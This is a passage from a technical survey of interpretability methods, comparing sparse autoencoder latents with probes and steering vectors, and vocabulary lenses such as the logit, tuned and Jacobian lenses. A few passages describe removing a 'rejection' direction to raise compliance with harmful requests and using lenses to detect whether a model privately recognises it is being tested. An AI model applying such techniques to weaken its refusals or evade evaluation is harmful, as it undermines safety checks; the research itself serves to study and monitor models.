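In one layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents aligned with the probe for L, one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for those starting with a capital. Such a split shows up in the F1 of a k-sparse probe, which here rose by about 0.08 when the probe could use two latents instead of one, and by less than 0.01 for each further latent. They count any rise above 0.03 as a split and add the extra latent to the main latents for the letter.

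Absorption produces a different curve. Suppose a main latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.80, and each of 20 absorbing latents covers another 1% of the words. The main latent's F1 is 0.889, and adding one absorbing latent raises it only to 0.895. No single addition raises F1 by as much as 0.03, although all 21 latents together would detect every word.

The test also needs a minimum score for the main latent. If an SAE had no latent for a letter, nearly every word would look like a miss, and calling these misses absorption would be misleading. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

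SAEs can also split a concept by combining it with others. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, an SAE can learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", so that only one latent has to be active. A probe for red then has no close match. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, "red triangle" has a cosine of 0.71 with red. The best combination of m such latents, one per shape, captures a share m/(m + 1) of the red direction's squared length, which is 0.50 for one latent, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. This gradual rise indicates that red is present in many latents, provided the share stays well above the level for random directions.

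### Concepts with two sides

An ordinary SAE needs two latents for a two-sided concept, and the two may not be exact opposites. Comparing a probe only with latents that have positive cosine similarity with it will therefore miss one of them.

Zhu and colleagues propose an SAE that allows negative activations. Their AbsTopK encoder keeps the k values with the largest absolute size, along with their signs. In one example, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They use HarmBench, which measures safety here, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to compare steering with different SAEs and with a mean difference. Each cell gives the HarmBench score, then the MMLU score, and higher is better for both.

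| Model and layer | TopK | AbsTopK | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK scored higher than TopK on both measures in all four settings, and about the same as the mean difference. This supports the idea that requiring latents to be nonnegative causes some of the mismatch between SAEs and supervised directions. Zhu and colleagues' other benchmarks provide weaker evidence, because the clear gain they single out is on SCR, which Chanin's audit found unreliable. A signed latent could also combine two unrelated concepts, one for each sign, so researchers need to interpret both signs.

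Ordinary SAEs also contain opposed pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of training, and some had tried to remove them. To find opposed pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

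where u and d are encoder and decoder directions. If both pairs of directions are opposite, both cosines are near −1 and the score is near 1. Two near-copies would also score near 1, but Sun and colleagues did not find any. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Each such pair rebuilds a single line in the residual stream, with one latent for each side.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents were artefacts. They took activations from layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE had dense latents again. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The activations themselves must therefore contain something that is active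 on many tokens.

The test does not show that each dense latent is a feature. Dense latents often fire together, so an SAE could describe their subspace equally well with different axes. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them. Of those they explained, some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some affect how uncertain the model's predictions are, and others promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. The last group could confuse a researcher using the first-letter task, which concerns the first letter of the current word rather than the next token.

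Some dense pairs seem to represent different concepts in different texts. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair and had a language model judge which side each continuation resembled. The judge was unsure 4% of the time when given examples from the same text, and 71% of the time when given examples from other texts. If the pair's meaning changes with the text, a probe trained on one concept across many texts would not match it.

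### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

An SAE may not learn a concept that hardly ever appears in its training text, because doing so would barely reduce the average reconstruction error. Suppose two concepts have equally strong directions, but one appears on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a million. Learning the first reduces the average error a thousand times as much. A probe can still detect the rare concept easily, because the probe's training set contains many examples of it.

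Whether an SAE has a matching latent can depend on the text as well as the size of the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an SAE can leave out a feature even though no small change to its latents would reduce the loss. This can happen if the feature varies widely while each latent is off. An SAE trained on web text met these conditions on web text but clearly violated them on code, particularly for features that respond to whitespace. Adding those features would have improved its reconstruction of code. SAEs of several sizes had the same problem.

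*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on clinical text and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model, Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs had lower reconstruction error on clinical text, and a linear map from the activations could predict a smaller share of that error. The Gemma Scope SAEs had evidently missed linear structure that a dictionary could represent. However, DeepMind's test on harmful intent showed that specialised training does not always fix the problem.

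An SAE may lack a matching latent because the concept was rare in its training text. To test this, a researcher can count how often the concept appears there, then train several SAEs of the same size and sparsity on text where the concept is common. If a matching latent appears in several of these SAEs, the original SAE probably lacked one because of its training data. If only narrower latents appear, splitting or absorption is more likely.

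### Concepts in the reconstruction error

When an SAE misses a concept, some information about that concept remains in the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. In the earlier deception example, most of the probe's margin came from this error. But that result applies to only one probe, and another direction might detect the concept from the reconstruction ĥ alone, so it is worth training new probes on ĥ and e separately.

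When a probe detects a concept in the error e, the SAE has missed that concept only if a probe on the reconstruction ĥ fails to detect it. If the SAE reconstructed every activation 10% too small, the error would be 0.1h, and a probe on either e or ĥ could detect everything that a probe on h could.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE error in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from activations to their errors and tested it on new activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and they showed that most of this was not simple shrinkage. They call the part the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

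In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same sparsity had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. Features that a larger SAE would learn therefore seem to lie mainly in the linear part. In support of this, SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their input less well than SAEs trained on the linear error did, and their latents were less interpretable. A larger SAE may therefore recover a concept that is in the linear error, although Engels and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that some linear error would remain even in very large SAEs.

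Solving for better coefficients with the same dictionary barely reduced the nonlinear error. Small and large SAEs also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens.

Early work on GPT-2 suggested that the SAE's reconstruction error was unusually important to the model, because replacing activations with their reconstructions changed its predictions much more than random changes of the same length. Daniel (2024) found that these random changes were a poor comparison, since they mostly pointed in directions along which real activations hardly vary. He instead used the difference between two random vectors drawn to match the covariance of real activations. SAE errors changed predictions about as much as these new random changes did, though this varied by layer. Engels and colleagues likewise found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error harmed predictions in proportion to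 their size. A concept found in the error may still matter to the model, but finding it there is not special evidence that it does.

### Why encoding a steering vector misleads

A probe or mean difference may also have no matching latent because it combines several concepts that occur together in the labelled data. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing the vector through the SAE's encoder and reading off the active latents gives a misleading picture of these concepts.

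A mean-difference vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, was computed for Gemma-2-2B from 340 pairs of prompts. When a Gemma Scope SAE encoded this vector and a vector of zeros, four of the five strongest latents were the same for both. The top latent had an activation of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, so almost all of its activation was unrelated to corrigibility.

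The encoder's bias can activate a latent that is unrelated to the probe direction. Real activations share a large component that is present whatever the text, and a latent's bias can offset it. If this component contributes −90 to a latent's score, a bias of 90 brings the total to zero. A mean difference subtracts one set of activations from another, so the shared component cancels, but the encoder still adds the bias. The latent then scores about 90, almost all of it from the bias. Making the vector longer does not restore the missing component.

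The second problem is that latent activations can't be negative. Of the latents that fired on either side of the prompt pairs, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative side. These should have negative coefficients in the mean difference, but the encoder can only give them zero. It can also activate the wrong latent. Latent 14004 fired on the negative prompts, so the vector pointed away from it. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either side, but because its cosine with latent 14004 was −0.82, the encoder gave it a positive activation, as if it were part of corrigibility.

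Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the original activations and subtracting afterwards. If cᵢ is latent i's average activation on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones, then

v = Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ + (average error on positives − average error on negatives)

This follows from h = ĥ + e, because the decoder is linear and its bias cancels. Every input to the encoder is now a real activation, and the coefficients can be negative. The last term is the part of the mean difference that the dictionary misses. Mayne and colleagues had not yet tested the method and cautioned that it combines the SAE's errors from both sides of the difference. Solving directly for sparse coefficients of v avoids the bias problem, but opposed latents can still allow several solutions.

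### Splitting a mean difference into parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a new SAE on differences between activations instead of on the activations themselves. They pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from a batch of negative texts and subtract. The SAE has only 16 latents, about four of them active at a time, and no decoder bias. Each decoder direction is a candidate part of the mean difference. They steer the model along each candidate, have a language model describe the change, and keep the candidates that are relevant, distinct and accurately described.

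They tested this on two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One mean difference was between answers to medical research questions and ordinary answers. In a later layer of Qwen, the method split it into directions for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. To measure how consistent each direction was, they used it to steer answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept added to each answer, and averaged the similarity between these names. On the medical data, the mean differences scored 0.14–0.21, while the narrower directions averaged 0.33–0.46.

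On a second dataset, of unsafe and safe answers, the narrower directions were more consistent in three of four settings. In the fourth, the mean difference was already narrow because it mostly represented cyberattacks. Selection explains part of the improvement, since randomly chosen differences between paired activations also became more consistent when Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to them. In most settings, though, fewer of these differences passed the filter, and those that did were less consistent than the SAE's directions.

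The "unsafe" mean differences also contained directions for rejecting harmful requests, which could explain why steering with the full vector rarely made the models comply. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a rejection direction, a score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.06 to 0.35 at Qwen's earlier layer and from 0.01 to 0.08 at Llama's earlier layer. The effect was small at Qwen's later layer and absent at Llama's. Because a probe or mean difference can contain parts with opposing effects, we should not expect a single latent to match it.

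The researchers set the number of latents to 16, so the method cannot show how many concepts a mean difference contains. But it helps distinguish a combination of concepts from a single concept that an SAE has split. Steering along each direction changed the answers differently, as expected if the mean difference combines several concepts. Steering along latents that split one concept by context, such as latents for capital and lowercase L, should instead have largely the same effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

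## Reading activations through the vocabulary

A token direction is already labeled by its token, whereas an SAE latent needs a description before it can be compared with a named concept. However, a token's direction in the intermediate layers is uncertain, because the architecture fixes it only at the input embedding and the output unembedding.

At the start, the model looks up each input token in an embedding matrix and puts the matching row into the residual stream. At the end, it scores each token in the vocabulary using that token's row u of the unembedding matrix W_U. Some models use the same matrix for both steps, while others learn two. A token's embedding and unembedding vectors need not be meaningful in the middle layers, where researchers apply most SAEs and probes, so they use lenses to read those layers' activations through the vocabulary.

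### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The oldest method is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried on GPT-2. It applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate activation h:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that every layer stores a concept along the direction the last layer reads it from. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along (1, 0), and later layers rotate the stream by 90°, so the unembedding row for "spider" is (0, 1). The inner product of these two vectors is zero, so the logit lens misses the concept.

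The tuned lens, from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first passes the activation through a fitted matrix A and a constant vector b, with a separate pair for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U · norm(Ah + b))

A and b are trained to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The *Tuned Lens* documentation explains that the extra step is necessary because layers may rotate, shift or stretch their representations. The lens no longer depends on layers sharing the same coordinates, but it is trained to predict the final output whether or not the model has computed that output yet.

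The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix J contains derivatives instead of fitted predictions:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J-lens = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

Each derivative measures how much a coordinate of the final residual stream changes when a coordinate of h changes slightly. The average covers every position in 1,000 texts and includes each position's effect on itself and on later positions. A token's direction at that layer is v = Jᵀu. In the "spider" example, J is the 90° rotation, so v is (1, 0) and the lens finds the concept. Averaging over many contexts keeps the model's general tendency to say a word and removes most of what is specific to one prompt. The method still assumes that one linear map per layer is good enough for every context.

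The three lenses agree in late layers because J and A both approach the identity matrix as fewer layers remain. The final residual stream is h plus whatever the remaining layers add, so J is the identity plus the average effect of those layers.

### Why the tuned lens skips steps

Suppose one coordinate of h is 1 when the model has inferred "Mars" and 0 otherwise, and a later layer writes "red" whenever that coordinate is above 0.5. A regression translates the coordinate as "red", because "red" always follows it. The derivative of "red" with respect to the coordinate is zero at both 0 and 1, because a tiny change does not cross the threshold. The residual stream also carries "Mars" forward unchanged, and that path has a derivative of 1, so the Jacobian lens translates the coordinate as "Mars". In a real network the thresholds are smoother, so the separation is less clean, but *A Review of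 Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives essentially this reason for preferring derivatives to regression.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100. For a question about the colour of a planet that the prompt only hinted at, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

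They then collected six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, and the tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token at every layer, and the J-lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network. A researcher who chose a lens by how well it predicts the output would therefore choose the tuned lens, which was the least suited to finding intermediate steps.

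Comparing lenses by their token directions can mislead, because lenses with similar directions can still rank a large vocabulary differently. In the first third of the model, the tuned and logit lenses' directions for the same token had a cosine of about 0.9, yet their top tokens almost never matched. Nearly all of the difference came from the tuned lens's constant b, which is the same for every input and isn't part of the directions. In those layers, the J-lens directions were almost perpendicular to both. Between layers 38 and 58, their cosine with the logit lens's directions rose to about 0.7, but the top tokens still rarely agreed.

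### Token directions as a dictionary

Because token directions are overcomplete, an activation has many decompositions into them. Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice by allowing only a few tokens and no negative coefficients:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

They find the tokens with gradient pursuit, a relative of the matching pursuit described earlier that also readjusts the coefficients already chosen. They call the set of points that such sums can reach the J-space. It is not an ordinary subspace, because different choices of k tokens reach different points. They call the approximation the activation's J-space component and the difference between the activation and this component the remainder.

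The choice of k is partly arbitrary. To guide it, the researchers kept adding tokens until the next one improved the approximation by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median activation reached that point after about 25 tokens. Those tokens never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions did.

### A small share of variance with a large effect

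Gurnee and colleagues tested whether token directions are important even though they explain so little. They used concept vectors built without any lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

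The model then had to think of a sport, for example, and name it. Before it answered, the researchers swapped its choice for another sport. With only two token directions, a swap exchanges the activation's coefficients along them. If the coefficients for "soccer" and "rugby" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. A swap counted as successful if the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers.

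A similar test used 90 two-step questions in which the exchanged concept was an unspoken intermediate. For example, the model might have to infer China before it could give a fact about the country. The vector was a mean difference over prompts that implied the same intermediate, and its token part used 25 directions and held about 10–15% of the variance. An exchange succeeded if the new answer ranked first.

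| What the researchers exchanged | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Token part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the token part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect depended on later layers turning it back into token directions.

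Variance measures the length of each part of a vector, but later layers respond more strongly to some directions than others. In the middle of Sonnet 4.5, MLP layers amplified token directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. As a rough illustration, suppose a layer amplifies the part with 7% of a vector's squared length tenfold and does not amplify the rest. If the two outputs are perpendicular, the small part supplies 7/(7 + 0.93), or 88%, of the output's squared length. An SAE that reconstructed everything except the token part would explain over 90% of a concept vector's variance but lose most of what the model used in these tests.

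The variance share is also a poor guide because random directions can produce a similar figure. Sixteen directions chosen from 100,000 random ones would capture about 3% of a random vector in 8,192 dimensions, and about 6% in 4,096. The evidence that token directions differ from an arbitrary dictionary comes from the interventions.

The 59% and 5% compare the two parts' effects per unit of length, not their shares of a total effect. In the naming test, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length, which lengthened the token part about 3.8 times relative to the remainder. The test also favours token directions because they are defined by their effect on what the model says. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never says the exchanged concept.

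Other tasks hardly used the token part. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the token part while it processed a question. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. They found this pattern on eight passages. The model evidently used information about the language from outside the token directions to write.

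The same split can make a probe and a lens give different results. In another test, researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens but barely moved a mean-difference probe for Python code, whose token part the researchers had removed. Real Python code moved the probe strongly. In a test of verb tense, a past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Both readings were correct, because the probe detected a property of the text and the lens detected a concept that the model was ready to use in its output.

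### Comparing token directions with SAE latents

To see how many SAE latents resemble token directions, Gurnee and colleagues passed each decoder direction through the J-lens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. The measure, excess kurtosis, is about zero for a bell-shaped distribution and large when a few scores are far above the rest. They also separated out latents that mainly promote the next token. The remaining latents that passed the kurtosis threshold made up at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer.

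One latent near the top of the ranking had a kurtosis of 20.9. Its leading tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, and it fired on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to output "limit". Latents near the bottom mostly tracked syntax and formatting. One of these, with a kurtosis of 0.5, fired on the first digit of a page range in a citation, but its leading tokens were unrelated to citations.

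A latent may have low kurtosis even if the model reasons with its concept, because the concept may have no single-token name or the latent may mix several concepts. In the early part of the middle layers, MLP layers amplified the latents with the highest kurtosis more than they amplified the token directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these latents may lie closer to the directions the model uses than the token directions do, since nothing restricts the latents to single tokens.

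They also gave both tools to an automated auditor, an AI agent that investigates why another model behaved as it did. The agent judged 18 claims about six transcripts. It did modestly better with J-lens readings than with SAE latents on four comparisons and worse on one. The test was small, and its answer key came from a third interpretability method rather than known facts. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also more unimportant ones, and finds the J-lens cheaper and easier to use.

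### What triggers a latent and what it promotes

A latent's description and its token reading often differ because the description concerns the encoder and the token reading concerns the decoder. The description usually comes from the texts on which the latent fires most, while the token reading shows what the latent's decoder direction adds to the stream. If a latent fires on the opening bracket of a citation and raises the scores of years, for example, "opening citation bracket" and "years" are both correct labels.

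The same reasoning explains the page-range latent. The texts that activate it show a clear trigger, but its decoder direction may affect later layers without promoting any particular word. An unreadable token list is therefore no reason to reject a description based on clear examples. A readable list is also not enough to confirm a description, since the earlier "John" neuron promoted the same name in both religious and computing texts.

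*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) proposes reading both sides of a latent, using the encoder to identify the inputs that activate it and the decoder to identify the outputs it promotes. It also includes the latent's indirect effects through later layers, which the logit lens misses because it skips those layers. Someone comparing a latent with a token direction should therefore look at what the latent promotes.

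### How the fitting text changes the reading

Two Jacobian lenses for the same model can also give different readouts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate lenses on English, Chinese and German text and applied them to identical activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

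To find out whether such readings have anything in common, they trained an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. Each row becomes an average row μ plus a few shared directions and an error r:

u = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

If x is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding, the token's score splits in the same way:

x · u = x · μ + z₁(x · d₁) + z₂(x · d₂) + … + x · r

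Every term is in the units of the score, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The μ terms cancel in a comparison between two tokens. In one example, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect" after a sentence about a programmer and a crash. The shared directions contributed 20.43 and the error contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from several directions connected with software defects.

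The next table shows how often two lenses had different top tokens, and how often the same shared direction made the largest contribution to both lenses' top scores. Each lens used 100 texts, and both percentages cover all the test prompts.

| Model and layer | Lenses fitted on | Different top token | Same leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, layer 22 | English and Chinese | 100% | 44–45% |
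| Ministral-3-8B, layer 22 | Two sets of English texts | 8% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B, layer 22 | Two sets of Chinese texts | 10% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-8B, layer 28 | English and Chinese | 66–70% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 | English and Chinese | 80% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 26 | English and Chinese | 51% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 26 | English and German | 50% | 81% |

The language of the fitting text mattered far more than the choice of texts within that language. Among cases with different top tokens, the leading direction still matched in 44% for Qwen and 60–61% for Ministral. Many of the disagreements were therefore between two names for much the same content, though this was not true of many others, especially in earlier layers.

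These results weaken one of Gurnee and colleagues' interpretations. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", their lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, and they took this as a sign that the model partly "thinks in English". The English word could instead have come from the text used to fit the lens. They also swapped the direction for "big" with the one for "long", and the Chinese answer changed to match, which shows that the direction affects the answer. But if translations share directions, the swap would work whatever language the model used.

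Sparse Readout Prism has the usual weaknesses of an SAE, since its directions depend on the random initialization and the dictionary size. It is also another case where explained variance is a misleading measure of reconstruction quality. For Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstructed unembedding captured most of the variance in the original rows but kept the model's top token in only 33% of cases.

### Concepts longer than one token

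A lens that names only tokens shows "black" when the model is representing blackmail. Such a lens can also miss numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one argument for another in simple questions, they redirected 42 of 48 answers about countries but none of 48 about number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it does not represent them along the directions for the number tokens.

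The template lens covers words longer than one token. For each of about 12,700 words, a language model writes passages that stop just before the word would appear. The method averages the activations at the end of that word's passages, subtracts the average over all words, and applies the regularised covariance correction that earlier produced directions between a probe and a mean difference. Using these directions to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The J-lens could not do this because it has directions only for fragments of the names. However, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does, which is understandable because both learn from correlations with the output.

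*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes activations with generated phrases instead of a fixed vocabulary. Its method, Concept Lens, takes promising first tokens from an ordinary lens and has the model complete them into phrases, such as "black" into "black hole". It then prompts the model to remember each phrase, follows this with an unrelated sentence, and derives a direction from the activations on that sentence. Each phrase is scored by how closely its direction agrees with the original activation.

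On 2,400 questions in each of five models, Concept Lens placed the correct intermediate phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the correct phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and the starting lens. The evidence about the activation comes from the separate score and from interventions with the derived directions, which changed answers as expected for the new concept. A plausible candidate alone is not evidence, because the model has the original prompt in its context when it generates candidates.

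### Noisy early layers and replications

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readings were mostly meaningless. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain something that the lens fails to read. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, suspect that the lens is failing, because errors can build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. Their R-lens treats some factors inside the normalisation and MLP steps as constants when it computes the derivatives, but leaves the model's computation unchanged. Concept Lens did much better when it started from the R-lens, placing 54.5% of phrases in the top ten.

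The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, uses the same altered derivatives. It also fits a separate Jacobian to each group of activations and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. A last step filters out spurious tokens. The lens is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. Anthropic reports that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. A better reading from an early layer would support the view that the original lens was missing something there.

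Anthropic invited Nanda to review the original work, and he and two colleagues repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 texts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and spelling errors, and had moderate success getting the model to represent a concept internally when asked. The tests on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks the cause could be a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

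The failure on two-step questions was more informative. In Qwen, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate. Nanda suggests that "Paris" may lie close to "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, so exchanging "France" for "China" would change part of the answer without a second step of reasoning. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate took effect earlier than exchanging the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. The explanation has not been ruled out for Qwen, perhaps because the questions were too easy. Nanda was still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some shared space and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it.

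The LessWrong post *J-Lens* reports a clearer failure on GPT-2, where the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Correcting for token frequency did not change this order. The result is less surprising if the scores mainly measure next-token prediction, since the J-lens was also poor at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may also be too small to do much of the multi-step reasoning that the lens can reveal.

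### Checking a reading with free text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary text rather than single tokens. One language model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. An NLA can express a relationship between concepts, whereas a lens lists "spider" and "legs" without connecting them. But because the two models train together, the first can add false details that the second learns to use.

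*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on steering vectors with known meanings. A judge model saw each method's output and tried to pick the right concept from ten. For mean differences built from 334 AxBench concepts, the judge was right 92.8% of the time with an NLA and 85.3% with the J-lens. For 119 vectors trained to produce behaviours, the figures were 85.7% and 71.4%. AxBench's concepts tend to concern individual words, which may be why the J-lens came closer to the NLA on them.

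The same study introduces a model that writes new texts to activate a given direction as strongly as possible. Its texts identified the concepts about as well as the NLA's descriptions did, at 95.8% and 83.7%. Unlike descriptions, these texts can be checked by running them through the original model and measuring the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with an NLA for detecting whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately recognised that it was in a test. They scored each activation by how strongly the J-lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" relative to unrelated words. The score separated 198 activations the NLA had flagged from 594 it had not, with an AUROC of 0.853. Nanda counts this as some support for both methods but warns that they may make related errors, because both depend on how the model's activations align with its vocabulary.
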